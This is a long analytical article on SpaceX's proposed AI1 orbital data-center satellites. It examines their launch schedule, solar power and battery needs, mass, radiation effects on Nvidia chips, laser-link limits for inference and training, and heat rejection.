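| Rate per year | Target date | Satellites per year at 150 kW (peak) | Satellites per year at 120 kW (average) | Tonnes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
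| 1 gigawatt | End of 2027 | 6,700 | 8,300 | 14,000 |
| 10 gigawatts | End of 2028 | 67,000 | 83,000 | 140,000 |
| 100 gigawatts | End of 2029 | 670,000 | 830,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1 terawatt | None | 6.7 million | 8.3 million | 14 million |

Even the mass in the first row is more than six times the roughly 2,200 tonnes that SpaceX launched in 2025. At 100 gigawatts per year, the factory would have to finish a satellite every 38 to 47 seconds, day and night. Tom's Hardware compared the 100 gigawatts with Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, the largest AI data center any company has announced. Hyperion should complete its first 2 gigawatts by 2030 and could eventually draw 5, one-twentieth of what SpaceX would launch each year.

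Musk also said that Starship could probably carry a million tonnes a year in about three years, or around mid-2029. That is less than the 1.4 million tonnes in the table. To launch 100 gigawatts with a million tonnes, SpaceX would have to reach the 100 kilowatts per tonne it assumed in the prospectus. So to meet the schedule, it needs a lighter satellite as well as a bigger factory and a working rocket.

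On this schedule, SpaceX would also exceed the number of satellites the license covers. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, launching 100 gigawatts a year would mean a million satellites in about 14 months. If the launch rate climbed smoothly from the end of 2027 and then held at 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would have around 360,000 satellites in orbit by the end of 2029 and a million by the autumn of 2030.

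After that, SpaceX would need permission for more satellites, because old ones would not make room fast enough. If each satellite lasts five years, the figure Google used for a Starlink satellite, a constellation of one million needs 200,000 replacements a year, which provide only 24 gigawatts. Sustaining launches of 100 gigawatts a year would require a fleet of more than 4 million, and a terawatt a year would require about 42 million. Huot said in the video that even a million satellites would have "plenty of room", but the schedule presented later in the video goes well past a million.

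### How Musk's earlier forecasts turned out

Musk's timeline for Starlink was fairly accurate. When he announced the network in January 2015, he expected a first version to work in about five years, and SpaceX opened a public trial in October 2020. The business has grown more slowly than planned. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that SpaceX projected internally that it would have more than 40 million subscribers and over $30 billion in revenue by 2025. Starlink had 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026, and the connectivity business, which is profitable, brought in $11.4 billion in 2025.

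Starship has missed its target dates by much more. In 2017 Musk gave 2022 as the date for landing two cargo ships on Mars, and called that date "aspirational" too. In September 2019 he wanted Starship to reach orbit in less than six months, but it took about seven years. In August 2026 Scientific American described the rocket as "beset by delays" in an article on the earnings call where Musk raised his eventual target to 10 million tonnes a year.

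As a product, AI1 has more in common with Starlink, which is a reason to take the plan seriously. But Starlink could begin on the Falcon 9, which was already flying regularly, while SpaceX needs Starship to launch AI1 in large numbers. A delay to Starship would delay the satellites even if Gigasat opened on time.

Starlink has grown more slowly than Musk's plan requires, which is tenfold in each of two consecutive years. SpaceX launched 120 of the satellites in 2019 and more than 800 in 2020, a sevenfold increase. Over the next five years the annual number grew less than fourfold, although the satellites got heavier. A nearly tenfold increase in one year is possible when the starting number is small, but the first increase in Musk's plan would start from a rate of output that took Starlink more than six years to approach.

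## The June design: structure, solar arrays and power

Musk's schedule requires thousands of satellites a year, so it depends heavily on how hard each one is to build. The AI1 design SpaceX showed in June is mostly solar panels. Nothing in the structure looks impossible, but the published figures leave little spare power even when the panels are new.

### A small body between two wings

SpaceX's *Starmind*, a web page about the planned constellation, gives the unfolded satellite's height as 20 meters. The satellite's 70-meter wingspan is slightly wider than a Boeing 747-8's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. It is about 60 percent wider than that of ViaSat-3, a large communications satellite that spans 144 feet (44 meters) (Viasat, 2023).

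The renderings in *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space* show a rectangular body with a long solar wing on each side. The upright radiators are edge-on to the Sun, at right angles to the wings, so that they absorb little sunlight. Rebekah Reed, a former NASA official now at Harvard University, had told Michigan Public in April that panels and radiators on this scale mean either very large satellites or very large constellations; SpaceX plans both.

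TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) gives the orbital altitude as 600 kilometers, while Musk said 600 to 800 kilometers in the video. At 600 kilometers, AI1 would fly above the next generation of Starlink satellites, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*.

Musk had earlier shown an illustration of a "Mini" satellite that might be more than 170 meters long and supply up to 100 kilowatts, according to *SpaceX provides detailed information about satellites for orbital data centers*. The June version is less than half as long but supplies 50% more power, so its wings must be much wider.

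### Room for 600 square meters of panel

Quartz (2026) gives the solar arrays a total output of 150 kilowatts, at 250 watts per square meter. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1,361 watts per square meter, so two short calculations give the efficiency and the area:

250 ÷ 1,361 = 18.4 percent

150,000 watts ÷ 250 watts per square meter = 600 square meters

SpaceX has not published the width of the wings. They must average about 9 meters wide if the body and the gaps beside it take up 5 of the 70 meters, or 10 meters wide if the body and gaps take up 10. Either width fits within the 20-meter height, so the stated size and power are compatible.

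The 18.4 percent efficiency is for the whole array, including the gaps between the cells, so the cells themselves are more efficient. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by the research organization Forethought, estimates that the array on a Starlink V3 satellite produces about 50 kilowatts from 257 square meters, or 196 watts per square meter. The study assumes cells that convert 20 percent of the sunlight, then reduces their output by 28 percent to account for gaps, wiring, heat and other losses.

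With the same losses, AI1 would need cells about 25.5 percent efficient, roughly the best that commercial silicon achieves on the ground. Forethought also models a more tightly packed array with smaller losses, for which 22 percent would be enough. Reaching 250 watts per square meter with silicon is therefore demanding but possible, at least for new panels. Musk expected to exceed that figure over time.

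### Simpler than Starlink, but larger

AI1 uses technology from Starlink V3, including the solar arrays and, according to TechSpot, thermal management. V3's array consists of four 19-meter blankets stitched together and produces about twice as much power as the previous generation's, according to Converge Digest. The technology was new in June, when Dahl said SpaceX was still going to use V3's panels. Starship released V3 satellites on its 13th test flight on July 24, according to Starlust's *First pictures of Starlink V3 satellites deployed during SpaceX Starship Flight 13* (2026).

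SpaceX calls AI1 simpler mainly because it has no large phased-array antennas, which are flat panels of many small antennas that steer radio beams electronically. A V3 satellite uses them to form 2,048 beams down to customers and 2,048 back up. AI1 doesn't need them because it would communicate with the ground through Starlink satellites. ORAC (2026), a user of a pilots' forum, reposted a model in which antennas and pointing equipment make up about 35 percent of a Starlink satellite's mass without propellant. The model's makers are unnamed, so the figure is only a rough guide, but by that estimate leaving out the antennas would also save a lot of weight.

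The power system is harder, because AI1 has to handle about three times as much power as Forethought's estimate for V3 and deliver nearly all of it to one dense block of chips, which nobody has done in space. Delivering 150 kilowatts at 100 volts takes a current of 1,500 amperes, which needs heavy wiring. A higher voltage allows thinner wires but makes sparks more likely, because a satellite in low orbit moves through a thin, electrically charged gas.

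Unfolding the wings is another risk. Each would have an area of about 300 square meters, three quarters the area of one of the International Space Station's eight original wings, which measure 34 by 12 meters. In 2007 one of the station's wings tore while unfolding, and an astronaut had to repair it on a spacewalk. If a wing jammed on AI1, the satellite would permanently lose half its power. SpaceX has more practice at unfolding solar panels than anyone else, but at one gigawatt per year it would have to unfold 13,000 to 17,000 of these wings annually.

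The solar arrays do not need to point precisely at the Sun, since an error of 5 degrees reduces their power by only 0.4 percent. But long, light wings sway when a satellite turns, and the lasers must stay on their targets while the wings sway. Forethought attributes about 20 percent of all failures on typical spacecraft to the equipment that controls their orientation.

Drag is less of a problem than the satellite's size suggests. In a dawn-dusk orbit the Sun is off to one side, so panels that face it move through the air almost edge-on. In the worst season they would present an average of about 200 square meters to the air. A radiator that is edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth has to face the direction of flight, which would add another 110 square meters. In average conditions at 600 kilometers, the total drag would be a few thousandths of a newton. The argon thruster on recent Starlink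 satellites produces 0.17 newtons, so it could offset this drag by firing a few percent of the time.

Atmospheric drag is more dangerous in lower orbits. In February 2022, a geomagnetic storm heated and expanded the upper atmosphere, and SpaceX lost 38 of 49 new Starlink satellites that were still at 210 kilometers. If Starship releases AI1 at a similar height, the satellite will have to climb quickly or keep its wings edge-on to the air.

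### Where the 150 kilowatts would go

Average power is 120 kilowatts, below the 150-kilowatt peak, because the processors spend part of their time waiting for data and so rarely all draw full power at once. Musk said it was "almost impossible" to get a GB300 rack to draw its full 140 kilowatts. Dahl based the 120-kilowatt average on xAI's experience with its own workloads.

However, the array's 150 kilowatts only equals the chips' peak demand, and the satellite has other equipment to run. The cooling pumps should need little power. SpaceX expects to cut the power used for cooling by "an order of magnitude" compared with the ground, where the best data centers spend 7 to 10 percent of their electricity on it. That would lower the share to about 1 percent, or between 1 and 2 kilowatts. A Starlink-type thruster draws about 4 kilowatts while it fires, and the lasers, flight computers and power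 converters also need power.

Dwarkesh, in *Notes on space GPUs*, adds 10 percent to the chips' power for laser links and other equipment. AI1 then needs 132 kilowatts at average load, which leaves 18 to spare. At peak load it needs 165, or 15 more than the array produces. SpaceX would therefore have to use a battery to cover the peaks or limit the chips to about 136 kilowatts. That limit is a small restriction if the chips rarely reach their peak.

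### Up to 21 minutes of darkness

Even a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes through the Earth's shadow during roughly three months of the year, although SpaceX's website describes the solar power in AI1's orbit as continuous.

At 600 kilometers, a satellite circles the Earth in about 97 minutes. It stays in sunlight for the whole orbit if the Sun is within about 24 degrees of the line perpendicular to the orbital plane. But the Earth's axis tilts by 23.4 degrees, and the orbit passes about 8 degrees to the side of the poles. Around one of the solstices, these two angles add up to 31 degrees, and the satellite spends up to about 21 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. At 800 kilometers, the maximum would be about 17 minutes.

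Running the chips at 120 kilowatts for 21 minutes takes 42 kilowatt-hours, or 46 with the other equipment. The battery would go through about 1,400 such cycles a year. To make it last five years, SpaceX would probably use only about half its capacity each time. The battery would therefore need to hold about 90 kilowatt-hours, as much as a large electric car's. At 150 to 200 watt-hours per kilogram, it would weigh 450 to 600 kilograms.

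Even this battery would not keep AI1 at full power, because the panels could not recharge it. On the darkest orbits, the array's average output falls to

150 × (97 − 21) ÷ 97 ≈ 118 kilowatts

which is less than the 132 the satellite needs. With the June array, the chips would have to slow down or pause for part of the season whatever battery SpaceX chose.

SpaceX gave no battery capacity in June. The cheapest way to handle Earth's shadow is probably to pause the chips there and carry a battery of about 50 kilograms for the pumps and controls. This would reduce computing by about 4 percent over a year, but the loss would be uneven, since around the solstice about a fifth of the satellites would be in shadow at any moment. SpaceX could even it out with two groups of satellites, one flying north at dawn and the other at dusk, because their dark seasons fall half a year apart.

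### Cheap cells that wear out

Starlink satellites use commercial silicon cells similar to those in panels on the ground, according to Forethought, and AI1 will almost certainly do the same. The alternative is a space-grade cell with three layers, each of which absorbs a different part of the spectrum. These cells convert about 30 percent of sunlight into electricity and degrade slowly. Those on the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3 lost about 1.4 percent of their power in eight years.

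Forethought estimates that space-grade solar cells cost $50 to $100 per watt and commercial silicon cells cost $0.20 to $0.50. At those prices, one AI1 would need $7.5 million to $15 million of space-grade cells or $30,000 to $75,000 of silicon ones. Forethought assumes that computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt, so space-grade cells would cost two to four times as much as the computers they power. They would also last far longer than necessary, since Forethought expects the chips to be out of date after about five years.

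Silicon is the sensible choice, but radiation damages it much faster. Forethought assumes a loss of 8 percent a year, partly because small satellites at about 500 kilometers lost 10 to 15 percent in their first six months. Those satellites had very little of the protective glass that usually covers the cells, so SpaceX may do better. At 8 percent a year, the array would weaken as follows:

| Years in orbit | Array output, kW | Left for the chips after 12 kW for other equipment, kW |
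|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 138 |
| 1 | 138 | 126 |
| 2 | 127 | 115 |
| 3 | 117 | 105 |
| 5 | 99 | 87 |

After about a year and a half, the array could no longer supply the chips with an average of 120 kilowatts. To maintain that average for five years, SpaceX would have to keep the array's power loss below about 2.5 percent a year or start with an array of about 200 kilowatts. At 250 watts per square meter, the larger array would cover 800 square meters instead of 600. SpaceX announced larger arrays later in the year.

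The 250 watts might already be the output at the end of the satellite's life, in which case there would be no shortfall. But if the array lost 8 percent of its output a year, it would have to convert 28 percent of the sunlight when new, which is more than commercial silicon can. The figure would be possible if the array wore more slowly.

The satellite may also need less power as it ages. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the chips fail each year, based on a large cluster on the ground. After five years the surviving chips would draw about 75 kilowatts, less than the 87 kilowatts available. On those assumptions the June array is large enough, but only because the chips fail slightly faster than the solar cells degrade.

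### What 70 kilowatts per ton covers

SpaceX did not publish AI1's mass, but it labels the satellite's 70 kilowatts per ton "vehicle efficiency", which suggests that the figure is based on the mass of the whole satellite. SmallSat News (2026) reported that the January goal of about 100 kilowatts per tonne was also based on satellite mass.

Narrower readings of the figure give odd results. If it covered only the computer, the computer would weigh 2.1 tonnes, while a complete Nvidia rack of this type weighs about 1.36 tonnes on the ground, including its steel frame. If it covered only the solar arrays, they would be two thirds heavier per square meter than Forethought estimates for Starlink V3's arrays.

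The whole satellite should therefore weigh about 150 ÷ 70 = 2.1 tonnes, or 1.7 tonnes if SpaceX's ratio uses average power instead of peak power. Internet in Space's *Starlink V3 Satellites* gives about 1.76 tonnes for a V3 satellite. At 2.1 tonnes, AI1 would weigh only about 20 percent more, despite having more than twice the panel area, a large radiator and a rack of chips.

A rough mass budget shows what that requires. Forethought's figures for solar arrays range from 2.2 kilograms per square meter for V3 to 1.2 for a lighter design, and its figures for radiators, including plumbing, range from 2.4 to 3.6. For the computer, Dwarkesh had heard that a similar Nvidia rack weighs around 100 kilograms without its cooling equipment and other excess parts. But even Forethought's most optimistic case makes the computer only 54 percent lighter than on the ground, or about 630 kilograms for this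 rack. The last item in the table is the mass of a V3 satellite without its solar array and antennas.

| Part of AI1 | Heavy version, kg | Light version, kg |
|---|---|---|
| Solar arrays, 600 square meters | 1,290 | 710 |
| Radiators, 110 square meters | 400 | 260 |
| Computer | 630 | 100 |
| Body, thrusters, lasers and the rest | 590 | 590 |
| Total | 2,910 | 1,660 |
| Peak kilowatts per tonne | 52 | 90 |

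SpaceX's figure of 2.1 tonnes is plausible because it lies between the two totals, but it is too low for a satellite with both V3's panels and Forethought's computer. A battery that could run the chips through the longest eclipses would add 450 to 600 kilograms, another reason to expect the chips to pause.

The arrays also need to be far lighter for the power they produce than older ones. The space station's eight original wings weigh about 8.7 tonnes and produced roughly 240 kilowatts in full sunlight when new, or 28 watts per kilogram. AI1's arrays would have to produce between 116 and 211 watts per kilogram. Dwarkesh puts most current missions at about 30 and the state of the art at 150, so the lightest arrays in the table would exceed the current best.

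The computer is the least certain item. Dwarkesh warned readers to treat all his numbers as very rough, and the 100-kilogram figure is secondhand. SpaceX can leave out the frame that technicians need to open on a ground rack. It still has to keep the metal plates that draw heat from the chips, and add shielding and enough support for the boards to survive a launch.

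## The June design: Nvidia chips, radiation and data links

The weight of AI1's computer was uncertain in June partly because SpaceX had not yet chosen the chips. Musk compared the satellite with a GB300 rack, which is still the best guide to what 120 to 150 kilowatts of computing can do. One such rack can run a very large language model. Training such a model takes thousands of racks, and the data links between satellites are poorly suited to that.

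### What fits in one rack

A GB300 rack contains 18 thin computers called trays. Each tray has four GPUs and two CPUs, so the rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The CPUs are general-purpose processors that run ordinary software and supply the GPUs with data. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory next to it, for a total of about 21 terabytes per rack.

Another nine trays hold the switches for NVLink, Nvidia's network for GPUs in the same rack. Each GPU can exchange up to 1.8 terabytes per second with the others, so software can treat all 72 GPUs almost as a single processor. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* describes the rack as a tightly coupled supercomputer.

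Memory limits the size of the model a rack can run. A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 8 bits each, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte, about 5 percent of the rack's memory. The rest can hold more copies of the model and the conversations of many users.

### The choice of chip

Musk said in the video that AI1's peak power "roughly matches" that of a GB300 rack and told viewers to think of the satellite as "a rack of compute in space", according to the transcript from The Singju Post. He said the reference design used Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, or possibly either Rubin or the GB300. So the GB300 was a candidate, but SpaceX had not announced it as the payload.

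Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, confirmed only that the first satellites would use Nvidia hardware, Quartz reported, citing Bloomberg. He expected radiation-hardened chips from Terafab to follow, according to TechSpot.

SpaceX nevertheless called itself "AI chip vendor agnostic" and said AI1 could take compute modules from any provider. This flexibility applies only before launch, since nobody can change the module in orbit. It would still help a company without long-term chip contracts, which could install whatever chips it could buy. But each new type of module would need its own power supply, cooling connections and radiation tests.

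SpaceX gave up much of this flexibility within two months. On an earnings call in early August, Musk said it had decided to "build exclusively on Nvidia", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Is Going Exclusive With Nvidia for AI Compute* (2026). On August 24, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the first satellite would carry an adapted version of its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which also has 72 GPUs. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the adapted version, Kyber Galaxy, takes up a third of the normal space. A Rubin GPU draws more power than one in a GB300, so the June design might not have been able to run 72 Rubin GPUs at full speed.

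### How radiation harms chips

Particles that pass through a chip leave electric charge, some of which stays trapped in the insulating layers. Over years, this charge changes the voltage at which the transistors switch and lets current leak, until the chip becomes unreliable or fails. Engineers call the accumulated radiation exposure the total dose.

A single particle can also flip a bit in memory or disturb a calculation. The chip isn't damaged, but it may return a wrong result or freeze until it restarts.

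Latch-up is more dangerous. A particle switches on an unintended path between the chip's power supply and ground, and current flows through it until something cuts the power. If that takes too long, the chip burns out. Heavy nuclei trigger latch-up more easily than protons do, so a test with protons alone can miss it.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) counts bit flips and freezes mainly as lost computing time, and destructive latch-up and accumulated damage as permanent hardware losses, which is the important distinction for an operator.

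Memory is among the parts most vulnerable to radiation because it stores huge numbers of bits as tiny charges. In Google's proton-beam test, however, most of the undetected errors came from the processor's own circuits. A particle can also destroy a transistor in the power electronics by making it conduct while it is blocking a high voltage. Engineers reduce this risk by running such transistors well below their rated voltage, but AI1 would need many of them to convert 150 kilowatts of power to the roughly one volt its chips use.

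### Error rates for a whole rack

Google's results allow a rough estimate of AI1's error rate. At 150 rad a year, the dose Google expects behind shielding, 72 chips as sensitive as its TPU would together make an undetected error about every 14 hours. About every day and a half, they would also have a memory error that they could detect but not repair. Each GB300 GPU has nine times as much memory as the TPU, so if these memory errors rise in proportion, the rack would have one about every four hours.

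The rest of the computer can crash too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tested the server that controls the TPU and found about one crash or reboot per 450 rad for its CPU and one per 400 rad for its memory. At those rates, a system with 36 CPUs would restart about 25 times a year.

These interruptions would have little effect on a satellite that answers queries. Even if every unrepaired memory error stopped the whole rack for two minutes, the satellite would lose less than 1 percent of its computing time. The actual rates could be quite different, because Nvidia makes its GPUs with different circuits and memory.

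### Shielding and error correction

A box enclosing a standard-size rack in 10 millimeters of aluminum, the thickness Google assumed, would weigh about 240 kilograms, more than a tenth of AI1's estimated mass. Packing the computer into a third of the volume would halve the box's weight. The box would stop electrons and slower protons, but the protons in Google's test had enough energy to penetrate 18 millimeters of aluminum, so each added millimeter helps less than the last.

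Altitude also has a large effect on the radiation dose. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates about 1,000 rad a year at 1,600 kilometers, behind roughly 20 millimeters of water and aluminum. Over five years that would total about 5,000 rad, well above the 2,000 rad at which the TPU's memory began to behave irregularly. AI1's planned altitude of 600 to 800 kilometers avoids this problem, but SpaceX applied to use orbits up to 2,000 kilometers.

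Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each piece of data so it can repair a single flipped bit and detect some larger errors. A watchdog circuit restarts a frozen computer, and a current limiter can cut the power before latch-up destroys a chip. Errors inside the processor are harder to catch. Running every calculation on three systems and taking the majority result would work, but The Next Web pointed out that it would triple the hardware. That would cost far too much just to prevent one wrong chatbot answer in millions.

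Radiation-hardened chips resist these effects better but are slower, more expensive and several generations behind commercial chips. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Van Berkel (2026) rules them out for AI computing because they cost too much, though he reports that Starlink satellites use hardened versions of two other chips. AI1 could use a small hardened computer to supervise its commercial chips. The hardened AI chips that Johnsen expects from Terafab would have to avoid the usual loss of speed.

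### What other tests and flights found

NASA's tests of commercial GPUs support Google's result on gradual radiation damage. None of the GPUs failed permanently at doses up to 6,000 rad, eight times the dose Google expects over five years, although some needed resets.

Storage drives did less well. *Learning in Orbit* (2026), a paper on training an AI model aboard a spacecraft, describes a test of seven commercial drives by The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organization. One drive failed permanently, and those from the most reliable manufacturer froze a tenth as often as the others. A cheaper part could still cause a satellite with well-tested GPUs to fail, so SpaceX needs to test the whole computer.

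A test from September 2026 suggests that one silent error can corrupt more than one answer. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2026), researchers fired protons at a small AI processor while it classified pictures. At one point the processor gave the same wrong answer for 39 pictures in a row while running at its normal speed. The system log, a limited memory check and the power readings showed nothing unusual.

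Such faults were rare. The researchers saw two episodes of wrong answers, at a total exposure that would take more than 30 years to reach at Google's expected dose. An operator could regularly send each satellite a question with a known answer and reload the model if the reply was wrong.

Flights have added little to these results so far. Starcloud's Nvidia chip and Google's TPU both ran language models in orbit, but neither company appears to have published error rates from space. A ground test with heavy nuclei, or a year of error counts from Google's satellite, would be better evidence of whether AI1 will work than another demonstration that a chip can run in orbit.

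### Five years without a technician

Chips also fail for reasons unrelated to radiation. With nobody to replace them, AI1's rack would gradually shrink. If a fraction *f* of the GPUs fails each year, the number still working after *t* years is

72 × (1 − *f*)^*t*

Forethought's assumed GPU failure rate of 9 percent a year matches that of a 54-day training run Meta described in 2024. Faulty GPUs or their memory caused about 220 interruptions in a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, which works out to 9 percent a year. Some of those GPUs may have worked again after a reset, so the rate of permanent failure could be lower. Launch vibration and radiation in orbit could push it higher. The table therefore includes a lower and a higher rate.

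| Assumed failures per year | GPUs working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Average over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 68 | 62 | 56 | 88 percent |
| 9 percent | 66 | 54 | 45 | 80 percent |
| 15 percent | 61 | 44 | 32 | 68 percent |

If 9 percent of its working GPUs failed each year, AI1 would lose 27 of its 72 GPUs in five years but would deliver 80 percent of the computing of a rack that lost none. The remaining 45 GPUs would have about 13 terabytes of memory, more than enough for a trillion-parameter model. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) recommends judging satellites by the "delivered compute-years" they provide, not by their capacity at launch.

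This assumes that each GPU can fail without affecting the others. If one faulty GPU forced SpaceX to switch off the whole tray of four, only about 15 percent of the trays would survive five years at the same failure rate, leaving 11 working GPUs. The electronics and software that isolate a broken chip are therefore as important as the failure rate.

The simplest remedy, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, is to install spares. If 9 percent of the GPUs failed each year, SpaceX would have to launch 115 to have 72 left after five years. That would be hard to justify, because AI1's solar panels would also weaken and might not be able to power them all. SpaceX could reduce early failures by running each computer for several weeks before launch and replacing the chips that broke.

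Losing cooling, the main power supply or control of its orientation would end a satellite's mission, even if all 72 GPUs still worked. The table leaves out these failures, so its figures are somewhat optimistic for a whole fleet.

### Laser links

Musk said AI1 would have laser links with a total capacity "on the order of a terabit", presumably per second. That is fast for a satellite, since current Starlink lasers carry about a tenth as much per link. But it is slow for a rack of AI chips, as the table shows. According to Van Berkel, a rack on the ground has 72 outgoing connections of 100 gigabytes per second each, or 58 terabits per second in total.

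| Connection | Terabits per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack | About 1,000 | About a microsecond |
| From one rack to others in a ground data center | 58 | About 4 microseconds |
| All laser links on one AI1 | About 1 | 3.3 milliseconds per 1,000 km |
| One current Starlink laser link | 0.1 | 3.3 milliseconds per 1,000 km |

Musk said the delay between AI1 and the ground is about 3 milliseconds. That is correct for a satellite directly overhead, but satellites above the line between day and night are often far from the user. For someone near the equator at noon, the closest satellite could be a quarter of the way around the Earth, about 11,000 kilometers away. The signal would then take nearly 40 milliseconds each way, plus the time Starlink takes to relay it.

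### Answering queries

Neither the speed nor the delay is a serious problem for a chatbot. A token is a word or part of a word and takes up about four bytes. If the rack produced a million tokens a second, its output would be 32 megabits per second, or about 1/30,000 of AI1's data capacity. Pictures and video need much more, but there is plenty of spare capacity. SpaceX could also send up a new one-terabyte model in 8 seconds at full speed, or in 80 seconds over a single current Starlink link.

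The delay is short compared with the seconds a model often takes to finish an answer. It adds up for AI agents, which may call a program on the ground many times during one task. A hundred calls at 80 milliseconds per round trip would add 8 seconds, which matters little if the task takes several minutes.

These numbers support SpaceX's plan to use the satellites mainly for inference, and the specialists mostly agree. Van Berkel considers inference in orbit promising if each satellite can handle its own queries. He estimates that eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, set up to answer many users quickly, would need a handful of today's racks. He expects more efficient chips to let them fit on one satellite. The Decoder also wrote that inference could work fairly soon.

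Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, expects inference to dominate early computing in space, according to Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*. He has an interest in promoting orbital data centers, so his doubts about training are more persuasive than his enthusiasm for inference. Starcloud's 2024 white paper was titled *Why we should train AI in space*.

### Training a large model

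Developers typically train a large model on thousands of racks by giving each rack different text. Each rack calculates how the model's parameters should change, and the racks then average their results before continuing. This exchange happens at every step, and the chips wait if the network is slow.

Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each group using roughly a gigawatt. In his example, they train a trillion-parameter model on a million tokens per step, with six calculations per parameter for each token:

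6 × 10¹² × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations per step

The racks can perform about 2 × 10²¹ useful calculations a second, so the computing takes 3 milliseconds. At 12 bytes per parameter, 12 terabytes of data must then cross from one half of the network to the other. On the ground, layers of switches give every rack a short path to every other rack. Van Berkel's satellites, arranged in either a flat grid or a cube, connect only to their nearest neighbors, through 100-gigabit-per-second links.

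| Network | Capacity between the two halves, terabytes per second | Time to move 12 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 racks on the ground | 28,800 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| 8,000 satellites in a cube | 10 | 1.2 seconds |
| 8,000 satellites in a flat grid | 2.25 | 5.3 seconds |

The satellites would spend 3 milliseconds computing and then more than a second waiting. AI1's faster links would shorten the wait only to about 0.7 seconds, because a terabit per second divided among six neighbors in the cube is 167 gigabits per second each.

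Assuming a million tokens per step makes training in orbit look worse than necessary. Meta used up to 16 million for its largest Llama 3 model, which would give the satellites 48 milliseconds of computing between exchanges. They would still wait 15 times as long as they computed. Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to the averaging, but developers can do it less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps. It cut the traffic 500-fold in tests with small models. If it worked equally well for the largest models, the links would no longer be the main obstacle.

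Faster lasers would help too. The 10-terabit links in Google's design would be 100 times as fast as those in van Berkel's example, but the satellites would have to fly much closer together than most do now. AI1 is 70 meters wide, so the 100 to 200 meter spacing in Google's example cluster would leave little room for error. Larger satellites would not solve the problem. If each had eight times the computing power, the cube would need only 1,000 satellites, but 100 links would connect its two halves instead of 400.

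Radiation is also a problem, because an error on one satellite can stop all the others. At the rates estimated above for a single rack, 8,000 satellites would have an unrepaired memory error every 2 to 16 seconds. Many large training runs on the ground stop after an error and restart from a saved copy, but training software on the satellites would have to continue without the affected one.

Van Berkel concludes that competitive training of the largest models in orbit is "not credible" within two to three years and that even ten years looks optimistic. The two-to-three-year conclusion is well supported, since AI1 lacks both the links and the close formation that training would require. The ten-year forecast is less certain because it depends on training methods, which change quickly.

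Satellites could still do part of the training. In reinforcement learning, now a major stage of training, a model generates many attempted solutions to a problem, and the developer adjusts the model based on which ones succeed. Generating the attempts is inference, so individual satellites could do it and send the text down to a data center that updates the model. The data center would then have to send the new parameters back up regularly, which AI1's links could handle.

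## The June design: getting rid of the heat

AI1's chips turn nearly all of their 120 to 150 kilowatts into heat, whether they are answering queries or helping to train a model. Unlike a motor, which transfers some of its energy to the load it lifts, a chip only moves electric charge in and out of billions of tiny transistors, and the resistance of the circuits heats the silicon. The satellite sends its results out by laser, and the light carries away very little energy.

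Over the long term, a satellite can only get rid of this heat by radiating it. Every warm object gives off infrared light, and in space most of that light never comes back. The satellite can't pass heat to its surroundings by contact because it is in a vacuum. It could boil water from a tank and vent the steam, but removing 120 kilowatts that way would use about 4 tonnes of water a day, twice AI1's estimated mass.

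### From the chip to the radiator

The heat first passes into a cold plate, a metal block on top of the chip, and then into liquid flowing through narrow channels in the block. In a GB300 rack, the liquid typically enters at 30 to 35 °C and leaves at 45 to 55 °C, according to manishklach, a personal technical site. On the ground, the liquid then transfers its heat to the building's cooling system. AI1 would instead pump the liquid through tubes in the radiator panels, which spread the heat over a large surface and radiate it away.

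Heat flows only from warmer to cooler, so the temperature must drop at each step. The chip is the hottest part and the radiator surface is the coolest. If the radiator has to run hotter to get rid of more heat, the liquid and the chip get hotter too.

Moving the heat is not especially hard. If the liquid warms by 20 °C in the computer, removing 150 kilowatts takes about 1.8 kilograms of water a second, or 1.5 of ammonia. NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021) gives design flow rates for the International Space Station's two main cooling loops that add up to 2.2 kilograms of ammonia a second. Pumps for AI1 might draw about a kilowatt, which supports SpaceX's claim that cooling takes far less power in orbit than on the ground.

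SpaceX would have to change the rack, though, because fans can't cool anything in a vacuum. Lenovo lists 118 kilowatts of liquid cooling and 18 kilowatts of air cooling for its GB300 rack. Nvidia's Rubin systems avoid the problem because liquid cools every component, as the company's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* explains.

### What SpaceX disclosed

AI1 has up to 110 square meters of radiators that carry liquid and unfold in orbit, with redundant pump loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. SpaceX did not name the coolant or give the radiators' temperature.

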